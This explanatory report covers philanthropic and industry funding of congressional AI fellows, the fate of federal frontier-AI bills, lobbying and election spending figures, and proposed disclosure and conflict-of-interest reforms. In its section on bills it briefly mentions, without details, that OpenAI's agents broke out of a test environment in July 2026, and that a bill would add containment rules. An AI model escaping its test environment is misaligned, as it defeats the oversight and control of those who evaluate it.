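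These fellows clearly worked on a policy that many effective altruists favour. But "supporting" export controls could mean arguing for them or giving technical help to colleagues who already handled them. The Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export control law whether or not it has a fellow, so it may have assigned the fellow some of its normal work. The profiles also do not identify a bill or decision that turned out differently because of the fellow.

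At first, Open Philanthropy's fellowship mainly staffed think tanks. Of the 15 fellows in the first cohort, ten went to think tanks, three to agencies and only two to Congress. One of the two in Congress, a former Nvidia engineer, worked on technology and energy for Senator Martin Heinrich and helped with the Senate AI Caucus. The other went to a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

The presence of other fellows makes it harder to trace any effect on Heinrich's office. By September 2023, he and Senator Mike Rounds each also had an AI specialist from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). That programme's six AI fellows in the Senate included people who had worked at Microsoft, Meta and Google. If either senator became more active on AI that autumn, an outsider could not tell which fellow, if any,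 was responsible.

Horizon's placements lean slightly Republican, with nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by late 2025. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. These placements are good evidence against the charge that the fellowship is a Democratic project. They don't address the objection Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised to the network's influence on which AI problems Congress discusses, because a donor could influence that through both parties.

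Some evidence suggests that the fellows disagree with one another. An anonymous person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some were sceptical of both. This person was presumably friendly to Horizon and relied on conversations at social events. Essays some fellows have published against apocalyptic arguments are firmer evidence, because anyone can read them.

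The first cohort's backgrounds were also more varied than critics described. Three fellows had worked at institutes concerned with existential or other long-term risks. Another had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in public technology. A fifth had worked on AI bias at the Census Bureau and organised for Data for Black Lives, which later helped to convene the 2023 congressional briefing on AI and civil rights. So Open Philanthropy funded two people who had worked on the harms it was accused of neglecting, although both went to think tanks rather than Congress.

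Fellows probably have more influence in offices that have not decided what they want. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains conservative staff on AI, told Transformer (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*) that congressional aides often come to him saying, "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI," with no further direction. A fellow in such an office could well end up choosing the subject. Hawley, by contrast, had written down five principles by June 2023, which left much less for a fellow to decide.

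### What happened to the bills on catastrophic risk

If the fellows had great influence over Congress, it should have shown in the work of Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young. The three led the Senate's AI effort with Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow in 2023. In May 2024 the four senators published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that they left most of the drafting of rules to the committees.

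By then industry lobbyists were starting to prevail. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House's AI task force, told Politico that spring that requiring licences for the most advanced models was "the wrong path". He had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, and said more of his colleagues now doubted the models were so dangerous. Young also told Politico that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned more about the models. His Horizon fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, so his case is weak evidence about the fellowship's influence, but it shows a senator could host a fellow without coming to favour strict AI rules.

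Two years later, Obernolte co-wrote the most prominent federal bill on catastrophic risk, the Great American AI Act. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of nearly 270 pages in June 2026. The first part of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) covers the governance of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, and defines acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

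In July the two members introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By late August the lawmaker Suhas Subramanyam was seeking a September committee vote on the bill and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

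| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | License developers of advanced AI | Outline only |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Give American buyers priority for advanced chips | Passed the Senate in its defence bill, but left out of the final version |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Test advanced systems before deployment | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
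| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Regulate frontier developers and override state laws for three years | Discussion draft |
| Obernolte's bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | Put the federal testing centre into law | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Require audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House |

The House Science Committee voted to advance the testing centre measure (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By early December 2026 Congress had still passed no law that made AI companies test their most powerful models, submit them to audits or get a licence. The defence bill that dropped the GAIN AI Act required the Defense Department to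 set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities, but that committee studies the subject for the military and has no power over the companies.

Recent AI incidents were a more visible cause of the renewed interest in 2026 than the fellowships were. Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the week OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and her office's press release cited the incident. In September, ten representatives wrote to House leaders to demand action on AI oversight, also citing recent incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Obernolte signed the letter, as did Ted Lieu, who in 2024 had wanted to know the specific threat before he would legislate.

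The July incident can't explain the June draft, however. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted that the draft followed a new frontier safety bill in Illinois and a White House order on AI security. Differing state rules give companies a reason to want a single federal law and give members of Congress who dislike state rules a reason to write one. Years of work by fellows and think tanks may have made it easier to draft such a bill quickly, but no published account appears to connect a Horizon fellow to this draft.

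### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

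The catastrophic headlines raised readers' concern about catastrophe but left their concern about immediate harms about as high as before. If catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, these readers should have worried less about them. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the risks of AI. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, because Hoes and Gilardi did not test Venkatasubramanian's argument, which was about lawmakers' limited time. A survey respondent can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but a committee that spends a morning on biological weapons can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas a fellow may work in an office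 for a year or two.

Congress's record gives the crowding-out claim little support either. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework combined licensing with liability for privacy breaches and civil rights violations, disclosure rules and protection for children. Blumenthal told the hearing that his nightmare was mass unemployment, which the framework did not directly address. The framework covered concerns about both powerful AI and present harms, and work on both then stalled.

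The AI measures that have got furthest mostly concern present harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The House passed a bill on household electricity costs in the same week of September that Saxena found 11 AI bills waiting for the House floor. The bill would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, the Associated Press reported.

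Critics could answer that Congress would have done more about present harms without the talk of catastrophe. For example, Steptoe's tracker listed a bill against deceptive AI content in elections as only introduced. But such bills had trouble well before Open Philanthropy paid for anyone in Congress. Axios noted in 2023 that attempts to regulate social media through rights to sue, consent rules for personal data and age limits had failed amid aggressive lobbying. Lobbying is a simpler explanation for why similar AI rules have stalled, and Hawley expected the same to happen again.

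Venkatasubramanian's prediction that Congress would deal with AI once and then move on also looks wrong so far. Three years later, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Congress has not yet used the "one shot" he worried about.

A better test would count committee hearings and votes by subject since about 2019, and check whether those on bias and privacy fell as those on catastrophe rose. No one appears to have published such a count. Steptoe's tracker gives the status of each bill, which doesn't show how much time members and their staff spent on it. Totals would matter as well as shares, because hearings on bias could grow in number while becoming a smaller part of Congress's AI work. Sorting the hearings would be difficult, since many, like Blumenthal's, covered both kinds of risk.

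## How does the money compare with industry lobbying and election spending?

Remco Zwetsloot argues that government needs its own specialists to stand up to corporate lobbyists. That argument depends partly on how much the companies spend. Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than six times the combined salaries of Horizon's 2026 cohort. AI companies and executives have also given more than $180 million to political groups. But philanthropic donors spend much more on think tanks than on fellows, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy almost certainly committed more money to AI policy work than OpenAI and Anthropic spent on lobbying.

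### The figures by year

The 2025 company lobbying figures come from Transformer, except Microsoft's, which Raw Story took from a report by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) and the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cover the third quarter. The election totals come from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

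| Year | Who paid | Amount | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $42 million | Grant to CSET |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $2.9 million | Horizon's first cohort |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $27.8 million | AI grants to Horizon and RAND |
| 2025 | Meta | $26 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| 2025 | Google | $16.5 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
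| 2025 | Microsoft | $10.1 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic together | $6 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| January to June 2026 | 11 technology companies and their trade associations | $41.8 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| April to June 2026 | Meta | nearly $6 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| April to June 2026 | Google's parent, Alphabet | $5.3 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
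| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | $1.97 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| April to June 2026 | OpenAI | $1.2 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| July to September 2026 | Meta | $5.9 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| July to September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | $7.5 million | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
| 2026 | Horizon | about $4 million | Salaries of 35 fellows (estimate) |
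| 2026 elections | AI companies and executives | over $180 million | Gifts to political groups on both sides |
| 2026 elections | AI super PACs | $79 million | House and Senate races |

The $27.8 million for 2023 is Good Ventures' $11.8 million grant to Horizon plus Open Philanthropy's two AI gifts to RAND, excluding the gift for biosecurity. The estimate for Horizon assumes that it pays all 35 fellows the standard $113,000 for a year. This slightly overstates salaries, because junior fellows earn less, but it leaves out benefits, training and Horizon's own staff.

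Open Philanthropy's AI programme as a whole spent about $46 million on AI safety and governance in 2023 and about $336 million from 2014 onwards, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. Those sums include technical research that has little to do with policymaking in Washington. Even with that research included, the total since 2014 averages less than $30 million a year, close to what Meta alone now spends on lobbying.

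### Which side the election money supports

The donors behind the $180 million support two networks that want very different rules, although the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, treats the sum as the work of one industry trying to buy influence. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

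*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself. If the Campaign Legal Center counted all of this in the $180 million, supporters of regulation gave roughly a quarter of the total, and most of the rest came from people who oppose strict rules.

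Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not use its gifts on elections, so they are not straightforwardly election spending. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, since money for a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Public First Action also doesn't name all its donors. *The Influence Machine*, by the blogger itbb, noted that at least $5.5 million had passed through the group to super PACs from people it did not identify. The public can't tell whether any of Horizon's donors are among these unnamed people. Critics could fairly complain about concealment here, as they do about the fellowships.

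A combined total reveals little, as the most expensive contest shows. In June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

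Figures for money raised are much larger than figures for money spent. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $50.1 million in 2025. By April 2026, the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Stan puts spending by all AI super PACs, on both sides, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, excluding state races and other spending by affiliated nonprofits. The Nation gives a much higher total of $321 million, but it includes money that cryptocurrency companies raised. The Nation also reports a $100 million pledge, rather than actual spending, by Innovation Council Action, a group aligned with the White House.

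Some political money would not appear in a count of election spending. In July 2026, for example, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is nearly four times the estimated combined salaries of Horizon's 2026 fellows.

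Most of the election money, but not all of it, went to the side opposing AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Lobbying money was also mostly, but not entirely, on that side. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic, which has supported some safety laws, spent more on lobbying than either OpenAI or Nvidia.

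### What the totals include and leave out

Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised with the government, but not how much it spent on each. Some of Meta's $26 million had nothing to do with AI policy. For example, Issue One reports that Meta tried to add legal immunity from child safety and privacy claims to a bill on children's online safety. Anthropic's lobbying isn't all about safety rules either. It hired a lobbying firm with mostly health care clients around the time it launched a version of Claude for health care, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026).

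The most misleading total is probably the $957 million that OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted for 2023. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* explains that this figure includes all lobbying, on any subject, by every organisation that lobbied on AI. Those organisations were of many kinds. Public Citizen counted 64 lobbyists working on AI-related issues in 2023 for Intuit, which makes tax software, four more than for Microsoft.

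By 2026 a larger part of technology lobbying probably concerned AI. Axios reported that AI had spread into debates on health care, energy, defence and privacy, and had overshadowed older disputes about social media. But no one can calculate the exact share from the disclosure reports.

Because lobbying reports omit research grants and fellows' salaries, a foundation can spend tens of millions of dollars on AI policy and report no lobbying. The reports also leave out some of the ways companies gain influence, such as seats on government councils and chief executives' phone calls to the president. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen all gained seats on a White House council that advises on AI, according to Issue One. Zuckerberg also helped persuade Trump not to sign an order on AI in 2026, which may have mattered more than three months of Meta's registered lobbying.

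Reported lobbying totals vary by source. The Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The Project On Government Oversight may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms to the companies' own, which would count some payments twice. Comparing Issue One's second-quarter total with the Project On Government Oversight's third-quarter total would show an increase of 70% instead of 22%.

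A foundation may pay or promise several years of support at once, so comparing a single grant with one year of lobbying can make the donor look bigger than it is. The $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023 would have covered more than four years at the rate Horizon spent in its first independent year. The grants to CSET presumably also covered several years, since it had to build and run a whole research centre. Annual income is a somewhat better guide to Horizon's size, although it too can include money for later years. Granted AI, a directory that copies tax data, lists Horizon's annual income as $13.3 million, which is about half of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025 and more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic spent combined.

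Counts of lobbyists have similar faults. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and 324 in the second, according to Issue One. Many work for outside firms with other clients. Public Citizen counted 3,410 AI lobbyists in 2023, but it counted each person once per client, and there were 2,136 individuals.

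### How many fellows would Meta's lobbying bill pay for?

Meta's $26 million would pay for 230 Horizon fellows at $113,000 each, the standard salary for the 2026 cohort. That is enough fellows for more than 40% of the members of Congress to have one each.

With benefits, training money and moving costs added to salary, a fellow in the 2027 cohort can cost $153,000, so Meta could pay for only about 170 fellows. Open Philanthropy set aside $2.9 million for the 15 fellows in the first cohort, or about $193,000 each. At that price, Meta could pay for about 134.

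Any of these numbers of fellows would transform Congress, which suggests that fellows are cheap. But Meta doesn't necessarily have as much influence as 230 fellows, or more than six times as much as Horizon's 35.

Meta could not use fellows the way it uses lobbyists. If Senate offices followed the chamber's conflict-of-interest rule for fellows, those funded by Meta could work on almost anything except the issues Meta cares about most. Senators know that a lobbyist is paid to argue for the company, so they can discount the argument. A fellow is much closer to the decision than a lobbyist, but the donor has much less control over what the fellow says.

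The number of people also matters less than where they work. The first AI specialist in an office may allow it to write a bill it could not have written before, whereas a fifth would add much less. Each additional lobbyist also adds less, and Meta already had 86 in the second quarter of 2026.

Companies can also offer candidates campaign support or threaten a senator with an $8 million advertising campaign, which a Horizon fellow can't do. Sledge describes how the AI super PACs copied a model from the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and supported those who did not. Such a fund can have an effect before anyone spends the money, because members of Congress may fear becoming its next target.

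But big spending doesn't guarantee results. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost. In October 2026 Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Spending on a safe seat is unlikely to change who wins, though it may earn the winner's goodwill. Researchers have also found only a weak link between a side's money and its success in lobbying, so influence can't be calculated from spending alone.

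### The same method in industry's hands

The fairest comparison for Horizon is with other outside funding for congressional and White House staff or their education about AI. Technology companies have used much the same methods as Open Philanthropy.

Two months after his article on Horizon, Politico's Brendan Bordelon described a similar programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the AAAS had sent six AI fellows to the Senate that October. They worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and for the Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon that Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds".

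The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was still advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. In July 2023 he suggested it over dinner to Sudip Parikh, who ran the AAAS. Mundie argued that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate on AI. The AAAS set up the programme in about two months. Mundie asked friends at the companies for money and gave a small amount himself. He said he acted on his own initiative, and OpenAI confirmed that he was not acting on its behalf.

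The companies defended the programme much as Open Philanthropy defended Horizon. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all said they had no part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and the AAAS said it did not let the companies influence selection or placement. Tim Stretton objected to both programmes, comparing the AAAS fellows to Banking Committee staff paid by Bank of America or Chase.

His objection is stronger here than in Horizon's case, because all five companies sold AI products or the chips that run them, and fellows working on AI policy could hardly avoid matters that affected those companies. But the companies supplied only about a third of the money, and the AAAS disclosed their share, whereas Horizon had not disclosed Open Philanthropy's share.

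The sums were probably small compared with lobbying budgets. If the six fellows cost $105,000 each, as Horizon's did in 2023, the programme needed $630,000. The five companies, all among the leaders in AI, would then have paid about $220,000 between them, and Horizon nearly a quarter of the total. In the spring of 2026, Meta was spending about $66,000 a day on lobbying, so it would have spent $220,000 in less than four days. The companies' money helped to pay for specialists working for two of the senators who led on AI, and lobbying totals would not have included it.

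The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit linked to Black members of Congress, had two technology fellows in House offices in 2023, one "presented by" Google in Barbara Lee's office and the other "presented by" Facebook in Bennie Thompson's. Both companies said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, called the practice probably legal but almost certainly unethical. The funding was more open than Horizon's, because the company's name was part of the fellow's title, but many people would find these fellows more troubling. This suggests that they care more about the payer's commercial interest than about disclosure.

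Eric Schmidt's funding is the closest parallel to Moskovitz's. Both men made their fortunes at technology companies and invested early in Anthropic. Bordelon reported that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, was one of several nonprofits paying for technology staff at the White House and federal agencies. Schmidt was by then a private donor and no longer a Google executive, so calling the staff he supported Google's is no more accurate than calling Horizon's staff Facebook's. But the objection to donors paying for executive branch staff applies fully to him.

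Companies can also reach staff without paying their salaries. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, a nonprofit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in late May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The institute's parent is a trade association that lobbies for a federal law to override state AI rules. Four days after the aides returned, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft of their Great American AI Act, which would override state AI rules for three years, and the trade association praised it.

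The trip is good evidence that the industry had access to aides who would help decide the bill's fate, but not that it wrote the bill. The headline says that the aides were drafting the bill, but those Shaw identifies worked for a House subcommittee, the Republican Tom Emmer, and the Democrats Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, not for Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the draft. The draft is also so long that Obernolte and Trahan must have written most of it before the trip. It would require outside audits of large developers, which would be surprising if the companies had simply dictated it.

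A company gets much less time with an office on a three-day trip than a fellow gets in a year's fellowship. But the company's own executives do the talking, so it fully controls the message. The trip also resembles David Skaggs's AIPAC example, since a lobbying group's affiliate paid for it.

### Open Philanthropy's own lobbyists

Open Philanthropy's affiliate, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, lobbies openly, but its official filings point to subjects other than AI. In 2021 it hired a firm to work on "pandemic and public health preparedness", according to Tarplin, Downs & Young's *Lobbying Registration* (2021). In the first quarter of 2025 it paid $110,000 to another firm, Kyle House Group (2025), which reported lobbying Congress and the State Department on foreign aid. The bills listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Open Philanthropy Action Fund* also concern foreign aid and the State Department's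 budget.

Legis1 (2026), a political news service, described two reports from Kyle House Group for the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000. It hinted at a link to AI by noting that neither report gave a subject and that the fund supports doctoral students who work on AI. This is weak evidence, because the firm had been lobbying on foreign aid a year earlier and the fund's support for students does not show what a lobbyist discussed. The two reports may also describe one payment, for instance if the firm filed a correction.

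At $110,000 a quarter, the fund would spend $440,000 a year on this firm. Meta spends that on lobbying in about a week.

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund spends much more on grants than on its own lobbying. It made 29 grants worth $16.8 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, and recipients may use the money to lobby. The total covers every cause the fund supports, so it does not show how much went to AI. Recipients would report any lobbying under their own names, so a search for Open Philanthropy in the lobbying records would miss it. However, the direct lobbying by safety groups that reporters have documented is small. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety each spent about $100,000 in late 2023, and Anthropic alone spent nearly 20 times that amount in the second quarter of 2026.

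### Small counterweight or large supplier?

Supporters of the fellowships can argue that the donors provide a small counterweight to a very large industry. Public Citizen found that 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 represented corporate interests. Only five of the 50 organisations with the most AI lobbyists were not corporate, and none of the 50 was an AI safety group. The five were two hospitals, the AFL-CIO union federation, the older people's group AARP and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

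A congressional office without a specialist can end up asking industry for technical advice. When Travis Moore was an aide to the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman, he had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill and found that nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions. He turned to a big technology company, which he told Bordelon made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, which pays for technology fellows and no longer takes corporate money.

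In the counterweight argument, all the money counts as pressure on Congress, and what matters is which side has more. Critics can reply that an office looking for its own AI specialist has very few places to find one, and that a few donors fund a large share of the candidates. Bordelon's two articles on fellows in 2023 identified at least 14 people who had worked on AI in Congress with outside funding. Horizon paid for five of them and helped pay for six more supplied by the AAAS programme, making 11 of the 14, while TechCongress supplied at least three. This was not a full census, and Bordelon was looking for fellows with such backing, but Horizon was clearly a major supplier in this small market.

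TechCongress follows a less concentrated model. It had placed nearly 100 fellows by late 2023, with money from foundations such as Knight and Ford. Moore saw it as a warning sign when applicants wanted to work only on AI, whereas Horizon and the new AAAS programme were looking for specialists in such technologies. The TechCongress approach makes a donor's favourite subject less likely to crowd out others, but it may produce fewer people who can assess the most advanced AI models.

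The comparison also changed between 2023 and 2026. According to Issue One, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists in 2022, and Anthropic began lobbying only in March 2024. In 2023 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures committed $27.8 million to Horizon and RAND for AI work, more than four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. Larger technology companies were already lobbying heavily, but on how to govern the most advanced models, the two funders together were probably the biggest spender in Washington. Most of the AI laboratories' lobbying came after these early grants, so it is misleading to describe the grants as a small response to it.

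The description fits much better by 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, then a record for each, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic set another record in the second quarter. Super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races, about 20 times the estimated salaries of Horizon's fellows for the year. Donors still fund a good share of the specialists inside government, but they are no longer almost alone in spending on AI policy.

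Money from Anthropic's employees could reverse this again. If 1% of the $23 billion in shares they have pledged went to AI policy work, that would be $230 million, almost nine times what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. But money from an AI company's staff would hardly be a counterweight to the industry.

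## What would make outside-funded staffing more accountable?

The objections to outside-funded staff concern profit, unequal power, concealment and a lack of accountability, and no single reform answers all of them. Disclosure costs little and works well against concealment, but it does little about donors' power. Public funding for specialists would do more, but Congress has declined to provide much of it since 1995.

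### Publishing who pays and what fellows do

Congress could create one online register for both chambers, listing each fellow's host office, dates, subjects and source of pay. This would provide the full disclosure that David Skaggs wanted.

Some programmes already publish part of this information. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* gives the names, host offices and subjects of its 2026 fellows. One works for Senator Eric Schmitt on AI and national security, and another for Representative Lori Trahan on privacy. Horizon also lists its placements.

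Voters would learn little about Moskovitz and Tuna from a register that named only Horizon, so programmes would also have to name their own large donors, perhaps everyone who gives more than a tenth of the budget. Donor-advised funds make this difficult because they let people give anonymously. Congress could accept fellows only from programmes that know and publish the source of every large gift. Horizon relies heavily on such funds, so it could lose a lot of money if those donors refused to be named, though the rule would cost it very little if they agreed.

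Disclosing what fellows do is harder. A description such as "AI and emerging technologies" doesn't show whether a fellow drafted a licensing bill, but publishing a running list of a fellow's bills might expose the office's negotiations. The office could instead publish the list after the fellow leaves. That would have answered the question about licensing that Senator Blumenthal's office declined to answer in 2023.

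Disclosure would also help outsiders spot financial conflicts of interest, although someone would still have to act on them. It would not give other citizens the same chance as funders to supply a specialist.

### Counting the people agencies borrow

Nobody knows how many people work in federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022, GAO-22-104414) counted about 520 outsiders who started assignments at the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration between fiscal 2016 and 2020. They made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian staff in any year, though the Defense Department could not account for all its branches.

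The Energy Department told GAO that 53 people joined it this way between fiscal 2016 and June 2019, but the Office of Personnel Management's database showed only one. The office requires data on outsiders whom agencies formally appoint, but not on those who come on detail, meaning they remain employees of their home organisation. All the agencies GAO studied took people on detail.

GAO recommended that the personnel office collect complete figures. The office refused, arguing that this would burden agencies and discourage them from using the programme, and that agencies already kept accurate records. GAO replied that the office could ask agencies for their lists at regular intervals, as GAO had done. Some agencies' records are also less accurate than the office suggested. In 2020, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency could not accurately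 say how many employees were on these assignments.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) again rejected this recommendation in its *Appendix* on open audit recommendations for fiscal 2026 and planned no action. Yet regulations already require agencies to report on assignments when OPM asks, so it could start collecting these reports without a new law. A government-wide count is also possible, since GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) found 3,996 agreements at 36 agencies over five years.

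Readers could not tell from the number alone who paid. The standard form for these agreements already records the reason for the assignment, the job description and each side's share of the cost, so the personnel office could publish those details too. They might show fewer donors than Ted Cruz expected. GAO reviewed a separate sample of 53 agreements and found that agencies usually paid all or most of the cost, and fully reimbursed the home organisation in 25 of them.

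Congress could go further and make agencies pay for everyone they borrow. Horizon would still find and train its fellows, but taxpayers would cover their salaries, which would give Congress more control over the spending. A standard fellow in the 2027 cohort would cost $130,000 a year. NASA provides some precedent for agencies bearing the full cost. In 2008 it set a goal that home organisations should pay at least a tenth, but it dropped the goal in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with could not afford to.

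Congress has also never settled what the IPA programme is mainly for. It began as a way to strengthen state and local governments. After agencies moved away from that aim, GAO (1989) suggested that Congress reassess and clarify the programme's purpose, but Congress did not act. None of these reforms would affect congressional offices, which the act does not cover.

### Keeping fellows away from their funders' subjects

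In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Tim Stretton proposed barring fellows from working on issues where their funder has policy interests. For Horizon's fellows, that would rule out biosecurity and most AI work, because Coefficient Giving wants particular policies on both. A fellow trained in machine learning could still help a senator with broadband, but the senator wanted advice on AI, and the donors would have little reason to pay for that other work.

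Stretton's rule could affect other programmes too. The Ford Foundation, which has helped pay for TechCongress, also funds advocacy on technology policy. If applied strictly, the rule might keep TechCongress fellows from working on the subject they were hired for.

A narrower rule could cover only financial interests. Federal law already bars people on IPA assignments from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. Horizon has no obvious financial interest in AI rules, so the law would not stop its fellows from working on rules that might enrich a donor. Congress could extend the ban to the finances of large donors and apply it to congressional fellows too.

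Under the financial rule, support from Moskovitz and Tuna would probably no longer disqualify a fellow from AI work, because the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Support from OpenAI or Nvidia would still disqualify a fellow, as would a large gift from an Anthropic employee who still held shares. The financial rule therefore addresses the objection about profit and keeps some specialists, but donors could still use their funding to promote their political priorities. Stretton's rule prevents that too, but it excludes most of the specialists.

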